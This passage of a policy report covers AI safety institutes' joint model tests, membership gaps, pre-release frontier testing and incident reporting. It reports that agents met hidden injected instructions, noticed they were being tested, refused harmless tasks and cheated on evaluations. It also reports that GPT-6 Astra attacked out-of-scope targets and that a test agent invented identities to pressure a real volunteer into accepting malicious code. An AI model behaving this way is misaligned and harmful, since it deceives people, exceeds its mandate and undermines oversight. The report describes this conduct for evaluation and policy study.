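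| Differences between testers | Prompts, limits on length, ways of extracting answers | Computing set-up for Chinese and Japanese | Models, settings and instructions to automated graders |

#### First test: three institutes and one model

The three institutes ran well-known tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, to see whether they would all get the same scores. For that purpose, it hardly mattered that some of the tests were already too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

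Three teams tested the same model on school mathematics problems, and their scores differed even though each team gave it eight worked examples and let it reason step by step. Singapore's result was 89.9% and the American one was 96.4%. The teams then compared their code and read the model's answers together. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, attributes the gap to different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and different ways of extracting the final answer from the text. After the teams corrected for these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and all three scores were within two percentage points of one another.

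The reading test produced a larger gap, this time because the teams had deliberately written different prompts, not because anyone had made a mistake. The Americans gave the model detailed instructions and asked it to reason before answering, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. The Americans measured a score of 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the United Kingdom 73.3, on a scale that penalises both wrong and missing words. A law imposing extra duties on every model that scored above 80 would have applied to this model in the United States but not in Singapore or the United Kingdom.

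The American institute also tested the model's knowledge in 14 languages and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the institute had supplied worked examples only in English. Other members suggested that native speakers help write examples in each language.

#### Second test: safeguards in ten languages

The second test took up that suggestion. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran them all. Australia reran the Chinese prompts and Japan reran the Japanese ones, to see whether a different computing set-up would change the results. Another AI model graded every response, and people who knew the language then checked its grades.

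*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that one model responded acceptably 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. Surprisingly, though, the models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages, by up to 14 percentage points for one of them.

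The automated grader was less reliable than its overall results suggested. It disagreed with human reviewers in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15% of Telugu ones. Most often, it accepted a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man would work for a DNA test. The model explained that the hair needed its root and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted this as factual and cautious, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged an invasion of privacy.

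Translating a prompt did not always make it suitable for another country. Canadian reviewers came across a prompt meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016. Vij and colleagues concluded that testers should adapt prompts to local law and culture. They also acknowledged that they had used only one run per language and that most languages had few reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little.

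The British institute led a separate strand on hacking, in which it put about 130,000 prompts to Mistral Large. The members had learned from the first test and agreed on their prompts beforehand. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this shortened the review and made the results easier to compare.

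#### Third test: AI agents

The network published its third test in July 2025, when members met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The test was the largest of the three, and the United States did not take part.

In the strand led by Singapore, two agents received 156 tasks in each language and a set of simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the user left out important information, such as which of two people with the same name should receive a document.

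*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported average pass rates of 46% for one agent and 23% for the other. Besides behaving dangerously, an agent could fail by refusing a harmless request or, on some tasks, by being unable to use the tools. When tested in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A more capable agent might therefore pass more often without being any more careful.

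Some agents also noticed that the situation was artificial. One agreed to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number, but added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". This makes it hard to tell what the agent would have done with a real application form. Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tools, partly for this reason.

Automated graders did worse than they had with conversations. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two graders disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, usually by being too lenient. They disagreed most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, where a shortage of expert reviewers would also make automated grading most tempting.

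The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two models on hacking and varied one setting at a time. Making the output more random worsened one model's results and hardly affected the other's. Doubling the amount of text the models could use led to almost no extra successes. The testers found faults in the simulated computers in 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have understated the models' skills. They advised evaluators to try settings on a few tasks first and to check that every task is possible.

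The three tests support a limited case for the institutes. When results differed, staff from several governments could inspect the code, find the cause and often fix it. Neither the OECD nor the UN Panel is set up to do that. But the first two tests used models that anyone could download, and none of the three tested whether ten governments can share dangerous findings securely. The best evidence of work on unreleased models comes from the American and British institutes working as a pair. The joint tests may also have stopped. As of November 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published exercise after the third.

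### The best practice document of July 2026

The network, whose new name is abbreviated NAAIMES, turned some of these lessons into written guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests and let software grade the answers.

Once the purpose is clear, evaluators should read the questions in each test they are considering to check that they aren't so easy or so hard that the models all score about the same. Keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that a model has already been trained on them.

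The members also worked out a sensible rule for the problem that divided the three institutes in 2024. Evaluators should always grade answers the same way, but they can vary the prompts. They should look for the prompt that suits each model when they want to know the most it can do, and keep the prompt fixed when they want to know how it works on different models.

An evaluator who tries many prompts may end up with one that happens to suit those particular questions. The members therefore recommend dividing the questions into three groups: two to five for exploring, 70% to 80% of the rest for improving the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. These shares are a rule of thumb, and a very large test would need a smaller share for practice.

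Evaluators should do a small trial run before the full one to catch faults. They should ask each question several times and keep complete records, including the version of the model and the company that hosted it, because the same model can perform worse on one company's servers than on another's. They should also compare automated grades with a sample of human ones, and read transcripts for signs that a model cheated, for instance by looking up the answers online, or recognised that it was being tested.

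This advice is useful, and a new evaluator could follow most of it, but it omits much of what governments most want to know. The members left out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model makes people better at a dangerous task, how to build a new test, and how to interpret a result. Two laboratories that follow the guidance should get more comparable scores, but a minister would still need someone to explain whether a score is a reason to worry. The guidance also gives no specific advice on translating tests, although the network spent much of two joint tests on that problem.

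The members did not settle whether a cheaper version of a test can count as good practice, what evaluators with little money should do first, or how to measure a model's awareness of being tested if the model does not mention it. The EU AI Office's safety unit and the French, Singaporean and Canadian institutes have published posts on good practice, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?* by ISED, Canada's industry ministry.

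The guidance draws heavily on American work. For many details, it refers evaluators to a draft by the American institute, which is part of NIST. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) had already noted in February that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of the institute's own efforts. Having a draft to work from probably helped ten members agree quickly, but a government suspicious of American influence may hesitate to adopt guidance based on it.

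### How the network is run

When the UK government announced that it would coordinate the network, it mentioned no secretariat, common budget or duty to publish. The AI Security Institute described the coordinating role as one for 2026 and used it to lead work on the best practice document. Members usually meet alongside a larger event, such as an AI summit or a machine-learning conference.

In *Safer together*, The Future Society had recommended something more formal, with a secretariat to plan research, organise tests, manage admissions and find money. It compared three models:

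| Model | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A secretariat that moves between members | No country dominates for long | Priorities change and experience gets lost |
| A permanent secretariat in one country | Stable planning and staff | Other members may suspect bias |
| A secretariat hosted by the OECD or the UN | Wider reach, legal protection and shared funding | Slower decisions, less focus on frontier risks and harder cooperation with companies |

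The network has a coordinating country but lacks the permanent office that the second model would need to work. This arrangement is cheap and probably adequate for a small group of specialists, but it would be a weak basis for a larger role. For example, if the UN Panel wanted a yearly test of how well safeguards work in 20 languages, nobody at the network would have the staff or the obligation to provide it.

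### Ten members with unequal roles

The most obvious objection to relying on the network is its small size. Adan and colleagues looked at what each member did in the three joint tests and found that membership did not guarantee much control either. In every test, the institutes that led also ran the models. There is no record of the Kenyan or Canadian institute running a model in any of them. Canada is a rich country, so lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, and the public record does not show whether either institute wanted a different role.

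Kenya's contribution shows why wider membership would improve the tests. For the third test, its staff wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran the tasks and set the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test.

Countries outside the network can still use what it produces. Its guidance is public, the prompts from the second test are online, and anyone can use Inspect and Moonshot, the British and Singaporean testing programs. Access to these methods helps less if a country wants a say in which dangers the institutes test for.

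### No power to compel a developer

Nearly all the institutes lack regulatory powers. The exception is the EU's AI Office, which can demand information from developers and penalise them under the AI Act. The others could still have a technical role, just as a laboratory can test drinking water without the power to close a waterworks, so long as another authority has that power. But testing requires access, and most institutes can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

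The kind of access matters as well. A developer may let an institute send questions to a finished model but refuse to let it study the model's internal workings or an earlier version without safeguards. The 2024 article on the OECD's site warned that a thorough evaluation may need this deeper access. Leading AI companies have since committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Even with access, an evaluator who gets only two days with a model may find nothing because there was no time to look properly.

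Relying on companies' goodwill could also make an institute reluctant to criticise them. Araujo and colleagues reported concerns that close relations with industry might affect the institutes' impartiality. Digital Watch notes that many members of Japan's institute work there part-time while keeping their jobs in industry. This gives the institute current expertise, but it also creates a conflict of interest when the institute tests a product made by a member's employer.

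A legal right of access would be best, but the network cannot create one. Its members could at least publish the terms on which they got access, including how long they had and whether the developer could object to the report. Other governments would then know how much weight to put on a reassuring result.

Critics also complain that the institutes duplicate the work of standards bodies and neglect everyday harms such as bias. These complaints are weaker if the institutes are responsible only for technical testing. Oliver Ilott, then director of the British institute, argued that a single body for all of AI's risks "would be like duplicating government itself".

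### Evaluators outside the institutes

The institutes expect others to do some of the testing. In July 2026 the network's members wrote that third-party evaluators were crucial to trusted adoption of AI, and that businesses and governments inside and outside the network would need them. Company leaders and civil society groups joined the members' meeting in Seoul that month, according to the AI Security Institute.

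A hospital in Nairobi and a bank in Toronto may both want to know whether an AI system works safely for the people they serve, but no government institute could test every such product. Independent evaluators could do much of that work, leaving the institutes to develop methods and run the tests that require official secrecy. Countries without an institute could also hire these evaluators.

But an evaluator can have good technique without being independent. For Adan and colleagues, independence means being able to choose methods and report findings without undue influence from the developer or the supplier of computing power. It also requires the means to repeat a test and enough lasting support to keep testing as models change. The network's guidance does not cover who should pay third-party evaluators or protect their right to publish. An evaluation firm could follow all of the guidance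 under a contract that lets the developer keep a bad result secret.

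## Which countries are left out

People who want the UN at the centre accept slower decisions so that every country can take part. Those who prefer many linked bodies would begin with a few governments and add others later. The case for the AI safety institutes depends partly on keeping the group small enough to share methods and secrets. How much this disagreement matters depends on how many countries are outside the smaller groups and what they would gain by joining.

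### How the UN's advisers counted 118 countries

In September 2024 the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI reported that 118 countries were parties to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. It counted these:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI Principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a GPAI ministerial declaration (2022)
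- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

The other 75 UN members had joined at least one, though 21 of them had joined only one. Only the seven G7 members had joined them all, because no other country could be a party to the G7 ministers' statement.

The Advisory Body did not count UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics, two 2024 General Assembly resolutions on AI or any regional agreements. Many of the 118 countries had therefore taken some part in international work on AI. Camelli and de Mooij nevertheless wrote in January 2026 that 118 countries "remain excluded" from existing international initiatives. The figure was by then 16 months old, and they did not mention that it covered only initiatives outside the UN.

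In February 2026, 86 countries backed a declaration at an AI summit in New Delhi, according to TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026). Only 75 countries had joined any of the original seven initiatives, so at least 11 of the 118 that had joined none must have signed this one. Adding it to the list would leave out 107 countries at most. But the declaration was non-binding and contained no concrete commitments, so signing it required very little of a government.

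The OECD's own groups have done little to reduce the number of countries left out, which stands at 118. The OECD lists Malta and Saudi Arabia as GPAI's newest members, but neither was among the 118, because Malta had already adhered to the Principles and Saudi Arabia belongs to the G20.

### A count for late 2026

Memberships that involve regular work are a stricter measure of inclusion than signatures on summit declarations. The table compares adherence to the OECD AI Principles, membership of GPAI and membership of the institutes' network. It draws on the OECD's list of GPAI members, the nine known adherents to the Principles from outside the OECD, and the network's membership in July 2026.

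| Memberships besides the UN | Countries | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Principles, GPAI and network | 8 | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| Principles and GPAI | 35 | The other 31 OECD members, Argentina, Brazil, Malta, Saudi Arabia |
| Principles only | 4 | Egypt, Peru, Romania, Ukraine |
| GPAI only | 3 | India, Senegal, Serbia |
| Network only | 1 | Kenya |
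| None of the three | 142 | The remaining UN members |

51 countries belong to at least one of the three groups, and 142 belong only to the UN. The 142 could be 141, because Al Riyadh Daily counts ten adherents from outside the OECD. Like the Advisory Body, the table leaves out countries that take part only through the European Union. Including them would add Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus and reduce the 142 to 139.

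The next table sorts both results by the UN's regional groups.

| Regional group | UN members | In none of the seven initiatives, 2024 | In none of the three groups, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 51 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 49 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 26 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 12 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 193 | 118 | 142 |

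The total is higher in 2026 because the measure is stricter. For example, it no longer counts the Council of Europe's convention, which several Eastern European countries had helped to draft. The four Western European states are Andorra, Liechtenstein, Monaco and San Marino, which are small but not poor. A country's absence from these groups does not prove that it lacks influence. China is among the 142, although it is one of the two leading AI powers and is founding its own AI organisation.

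Most African countries, though, are absent from all three groups and probably lack influence as well. Only Egypt, Kenya and Senegal belong to any of them, and each belongs to a different one, so no African government can currently bring what it learns in one group to another.

### Why so few countries have joined

The OECD's Recommendation is open to non-member governments, but few have adhered to it. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* lists 42 countries supporting the Principles in 2019, and the OECD now counts 47. Two of the six original non-member adherents, Colombia and Costa Rica, have since joined the OECD.

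GPAI is harder to join. Besides adhering to the Principles and paying the yearly fee, a country must show that it actively promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights. It must also be able to nominate experts who know enough about AI to contribute. The existing members then decide by consensus, so a single government can block an application.

The group depends on experts' work, so it is understandable that governments must nominate experts to join. But this means a government that wants to join to gain expertise must already have some. For most countries, finding specialists whom a ministry can spare is harder than paying the fee.

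Some countries may see little reason to join. Governments with few officials will choose the groups that offer them something they need. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish China's organisation in July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Panama belong to none of the three groups in the table, but in June 2026 they joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths.

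### Governments put capacity-building first

The UN asked what people wanted from the first Global Dialogue and received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked highly.

An institute that followed the governments' ranking would train foreign testers, translate tests and help ministries check the systems they buy, while one that followed most of the other groups would concentrate on dangerous capabilities in frontier models. An institute with only a few employees would find it hard to choose between these priorities.

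Much of what governments mean by capacity is more than any institute can provide. Boechat (2026) reports in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* that about two billion people were still offline that year. From April to June, 28.8% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in poorer ones. Camelli and de Mooij cite an ITU finding that more than 150 countries have no major computing centre for AI.

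The UN's Advisory Body estimated that serious help with AI capacity would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind from companies. Even the lower figure for a single year is more than the total budget the British institute had in 2024 to last until 2030. The institutes could teach other governments to test AI, but they could not pay for data centres.

The two priorities are closer on testing than the rankings suggest. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said many countries cannot test models developed elsewhere or prepare for incidents such as cyberattacks. Global Issues reported that he cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. A country without such a team may learn that a model is dangerous but still have nobody to respond to an attack.

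UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the UN Panel's finding that people can get round a model's safeguards more easily in some languages with little training data. The Panel recommends tests developed with native speakers. A health ministry that learned to run such tests on a chatbot would improve both its own skills and its patients' safety.

What a country needs to test also depends on how it obtains AI. In the same brief, the Panel described three routes, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026): using existing systems, running or adapting open models, and building new ones. A country that buys a finished service needs to know whether it works for local people. A country that retrains an open model on local data also needs to check that the retraining has not weakened the safeguards, which a foreign institute could not have tested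 before the model's release.

Joining the OECD would not close these gaps by itself. According to OECD figures reported by Boechat, 83% of member countries have bodies responsible for governing AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before an agency starts using a system.

The consultation is also a rough guide to opinion, because written submissions are not votes and the ranking does not show how strongly each government preferred capacity to safety. Some groups had priorities that fit neither heading well. In *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, the Forum and the Global South Alliance, two civil society coalitions, asked for an approach to AI led by the Global South and based on human rights, development and respect for the planet's limits.

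### What Kenya has and Barbados lacks

Kenya is the only country in the institutes' network that belongs to neither GPAI nor the group behind the OECD AI Principles. It wrote ten fraud tasks for the third joint test, which suggests an interest in crimes that already affect ordinary people, though so few tasks are weak evidence of a national priority. Membership in the network let Kenya add those crimes to an international test, but apparently did not let it run the test.

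Barbados belongs to none of the three groups. Its government hosted the Bridgetown summit with the UN in November 2026, where Prime Minister Mottley said that small states often get no say in rules they have to live with, allAfrica reported. She wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua, the Call asked governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations for the extra investment in AI capacity. Participants also wanted stronger institutions, especially in poorer countries, to manage and respond to AI risks. They saw the proposed regional chip pools as a way to give every country a basic level of computing power. Although the Call's title refers to safety, much of this is closer to the governments' ranking in the UN consultation than to the safety-first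 ranking.

Safety was still a large part of the meeting. Participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. This was probably the call by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, which 32 states and the European Commission had signed by 20 November. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded that call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Finland and Norway are both OECD members, so not all of the requests made in Bridgetown came from excluded countries.

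Mottley's demand for a way to switch off a purchased model shows the limits of joining the institutes' network. A seller may refuse to give a small country that power because losing the customer would do it little harm. The network could help Barbados test whether such a switch worked, but most institutes cannot make a company provide one. Countries that bought AI together would have more bargaining power.

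The requests that allAfrica and Xinhua reported from Bridgetown did not include a place in the network. Excluded governments may prefer money and legal control to more meetings. But they have no say in which dangers the network's members test for. Regional testing partnerships might give them some influence without full membership.

### How to tell whether wider membership helps

Nobody has shown that adding countries improves or slows technical work on AI. The network has never admitted a new member, so there is no expansion to study. It has published no joint tests since July 2025 and took 20 months to finish its first guidance document, but new members cannot have caused those delays.

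The UN Panel's members come from 37 countries, yet they wrote their preliminary report much faster than governments had negotiated the terms of their work. Delay may depend more on how many governments must approve a text than on how many countries the experts who write it come from. The network could therefore admit testers from more countries without giving every government a veto over the results.

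To test whether wider membership improves their work, the institutes could give the same model two sets of tasks. Current members would write the first set and have it translated, and testers from countries outside the network would write the second. If the second set exposed serious failures that the first had missed, and other institutes could reproduce them, there would be a good case for including those testers. If both sets exposed the same failures, hiring native speakers to check translations might be enough.

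The network would also need to measure the drawbacks of including more countries. It could record how long each test took from the first meeting to publication, how many staff hours went into coordination, and which questions members left out because they could not agree. It should also check whether developers offered less access, or institutes withheld more results, when more governments took part. Either change would do the most damage to tests on weapons and hacking, and outsiders would struggle to detect it because institutes often keep those results secret. In response, the network could keep those tests in a smaller group and open the others to more countries.

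A fair comparison would add several countries to one part of a joint test and keep a similar part at its present size. The network has divided work this way before, since its third joint test had two separate strands. The tasks in both parts would have to be equally difficult, because a new test in an unfamiliar language takes longer whoever runs it. One trial could not settle the question, but it would provide better evidence than either side has now. Members should decide beforehand how much delay they would accept in return for finding new failures. Otherwise, both sides could claim that the same result proved them right.

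## Which tasks no body fully performs

A country could join both the OECD's groups and the institutes' network and still need work that nobody does. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight tasks that governments might want done internationally. Bengio co-wrote it, as did several people who worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that an international body would presumably have to check. They wrote it while the UK was still planning the taskforce that became its AI safety institute, so the list also helps measure three years of progress.

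### Eight tasks in 2023 and 2026

Ho and colleagues put the first four tasks under science and technology and the other four under making and enforcing rules. In the table, a task counts as covered if an international body does it regularly for countries worldwide. It counts as partly covered if the work reaches only some countries or leaves out an important part of the task.

| Task | What it involves | Who did it in 2023 | Late 2026 |
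|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Finding out how AI can be dangerous or unreliable, and how to fix it | Nobody; the UK and US had plans | Partly covered: the institutes do research and share methods |
| Consensus on opportunities and risks | Helping governments reach a common view of the evidence | OECD, GPAI, G7, ITU | Covered: UN Panel, International AI Safety Report, OECD |
| Developing frontier AI | Building an advanced model jointly | Nobody | Empty |
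| Access to AI | Giving poorer countries models, training and infrastructure | Nobody | Partly covered: a UN-supported network of training centres, but no global fund |
| Safety norms and standards | Agreeing how developers should build and release AI | International standards bodies | Partly covered: many principles and codes, but no common limit on dangerous skills |
| Help with standards | Showing governments and companies how to apply them | Almost nobody | Partly covered: OECD toolkit, UNESCO assessments, the network's testing guidance |
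| Monitoring compliance | Auditing developers and issuing certificates or licences | Nobody | Empty worldwide; the EU enforces its own law |
| Control of inputs | Managing who gets chips, models and data | American, Japanese and Dutch export controls | Partly covered: national controls, but no international body |

Report writing is the best-covered task. Several bodies were already doing it in 2023, and it takes few resources and commits governments to very little. Safety research has also grown. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads an international fund that has raised £27 million and chosen 60 projects. But the researchers work in separate teams, whereas Ho and colleagues had imagined a joint project that would give leading scientists computing power and access to advanced models.

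One of the two empty rows, joint development of a frontier model, may not matter much. Ho and colleagues considered four purposes that such a model might serve, and answered "maybe" for three and "no" for the fourth. The lack of anyone to monitor compliance is more serious, because most of the promises developers have made since 2023 depend on monitoring.

Testing new models and warning other governments about incidents both became urgent in 2026, but neither has its own row in the table. Ho and colleagues split testing between research, which includes studying dangerous skills, and compliance, which includes audits. They did not list incident warnings.

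### Testing a frontier model before release

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had gone through a security review. The testers planted no weakness for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, according to the news site Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. AISI had expected the test to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

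AISI ran the test with the model's safeguards against hacking switched off. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. A customer using the public version therefore might not be able to break into a real company. But a government needs to know what a model can do without safeguards, because someone may steal the model or find a way around its safeguards.

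#### Who knew about Astra's skills, and when

OpenAI gave the first public warning on 7 August, when it wrote that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. One way to reach that level is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published on 28 September 2026, reports that in these simulations the model attacked targets outside its assignment more often than two earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers. The Zero Energy results followed two months later, when the public could already use GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on.

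The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on the same day as the Zero Energy results, so it almost certainly knew about them beforehand. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours. One public body measured the danger and another told people what to do about it, which is how testing ought to help a government.

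But British law did not require OpenAI to provide the models. The Australian newspaper Shepparton News reported that AISI gets them under voluntary agreements with the big developers. AISI also has no known duty to share its results with the network, let alone with the OECD or the UN.

Other institutes could use the December finding to advise their own governments, and those with access to Astra could try to reproduce it. Much of the closest cooperation has been between pairs of countries. AISI and the American institute jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. Earlier in 2026, AISI made an agreement with Australia's institute, and the British and German governments issued a joint statement on AI safety.

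The OECD could add little to the finding because it does not test models. It could pass the NCSC's advice to ministries through its expert groups and look for countries that have no plan for such attacks. The UN Panel could explain the result to all 193 member states, including why the test conditions matter. It could also report that a voluntary system left some governments uninformed, but it could not tell governments to make testing compulsory.

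#### What the network lacks for testing

The larger institutes have the skill to test frontier models, but AISI has learned that this work can be dangerous. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. It gave the AI agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

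In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a real volunteer to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving the system, but nobody was monitoring the agents as they worked. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour and has since begun adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

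A smaller institute would need similar protection before it could safely run such tests, so new members would need secure computers as well as training. They would also need to know how to catch a model that cheats. AISI says cheating happened in all of its hacking evaluations.

Still, most members lack access to frontier models before release and have no authority to demand it. That, more than lack of skill, is why they do not test them. The United States has a framework for seeing some models early, but it is officially voluntary. The EU's AI Office has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run evaluations and request access to models, according to The Next Web, which counted 36 people in the unit responsible. But the EU's AI Act does not require developers to wait for the office to test a model before they release it.

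Wider membership would help countries understand the results and add tests in their own languages, but it would not give them access to a model that its developer refuses to share.

### How the OECD finds out about incidents

Testing cannot catch every danger, so governments also need to hear quickly when something goes wrong. The OECD's incident monitor gathers news stories about AI from around the world. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it worked in 2025.

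A commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD takes the groups that mention AI and uses a small language model to discard those that seem irrelevant. A larger model then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The same two models also classify each article separately, and if most of the articles get a different label from the event, the event's label is changed to match. Another model writes a summary and fills in details such as the country, the kind of harm and who suffered it, using the top three articles, each from a different outlet. Finally, the system compares the event with similar ones and merges duplicates.

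An event counts as an incident only if it involves injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. For example, if an AI system gives a patient the wrong dose of medicine and the patient falls ill, that is an incident, but if a nurse notices the error in time, it is only a hazard.

The monitor covers many countries and does not require companies to report anything. But the OECD does not check whether the news stories are true, and it expects to catch only some of the world's incidents. OECD's *AI Incidents* explains that it started with the media because many incidents never become public. The daily total is also uncertain, since the methodology gives about ten incidents and hazards a day in one passage and an average of 30 in another.

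News coverage also follows public interest. In a 2026 paper, the OECD sorted the monitor's stories into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracked each theme's share of the coverage over time. These shares show what journalists write about, but a rising share does not prove that a danger is growing. The monitor is best for studying broad patterns and poorly suited to urgent warnings, because it covers events from one to four days earlier and misses anything a company has kept secret.

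#### What the common reporting framework asks for

The OECD also has a standard form for describing an incident, which could fill some of these gaps. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, began with 88 possible questions from four sources, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. They kept 29. Ten had appeared in at least three sources, and the other 19 were chosen for the detail they added.

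Anyone may use the form, including a company, an official or a member of the public who suffered harm. Seven answers are compulsory:

- a title
- a description of what happened
- how the AI system was involved
- who is reporting it
- supporting material
- how severe it was, from a hazard to a disaster
- what kind of harm it caused

The optional questions cover the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation behind it. Making them optional makes sense for a member of the public who may not know which model a bank or hospital uses, but a government trying to stop further harm would need those details first. Perset and colleagues expected this kind of problem and said that authorities could make more of the questions compulsory.

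The form has no legal force, no deadline, and no guidance on what to do after an incident. It is meant to help countries collect information in the same way, so that a report from Brazil can be compared with one from Japan. The OECD planned to accept such reports directly through its monitor and was still developing that service in 2025. In its 2026 submission to the UN, the OECD offered the framework as a starting point for countries designing their own reporting systems.

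### Legal duties to report in California and the EU

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out seven choices for designing a reporting system, including its policy goal and who submits the reports. The OECD wants to learn from many incidents and takes information from anyone. California and the EU want to supervise particular companies, so they require those companies to report.

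California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. A frontier developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES, the state's emergency office, and less time if someone is at imminent risk of death, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Catastrophic risk was meant to cover more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Cal OES accepts both the incident reports and the summaries confidentially.

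The public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The office may share them with the governor and legislators, but it may first remove what companies call trade secrets. From 2027 it will also produce a summary report. A foreign government would therefore have no guarantee of hearing about a serious incident in time to act.

The EU's main reporting duty is in Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice accept more exact deadlines. Under a separate duty, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, report to national authorities, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

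| | OECD monitor and form | California | EU duty for powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies information | News outlets; anyone may use the form | Frontier developers | Providers of the models |
| What it covers | Harm, or events that could plausibly lead to it | Critical safety incidents, such as deaths or injuries | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | None | 15 days, or less if someone's life is in imminent danger | Without undue delay; under the code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for other serious harm |
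| Who receives it | The public | The state emergency office | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A summary by the law firm O'Melveny gives the penalty in California, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the EU's deadlines.

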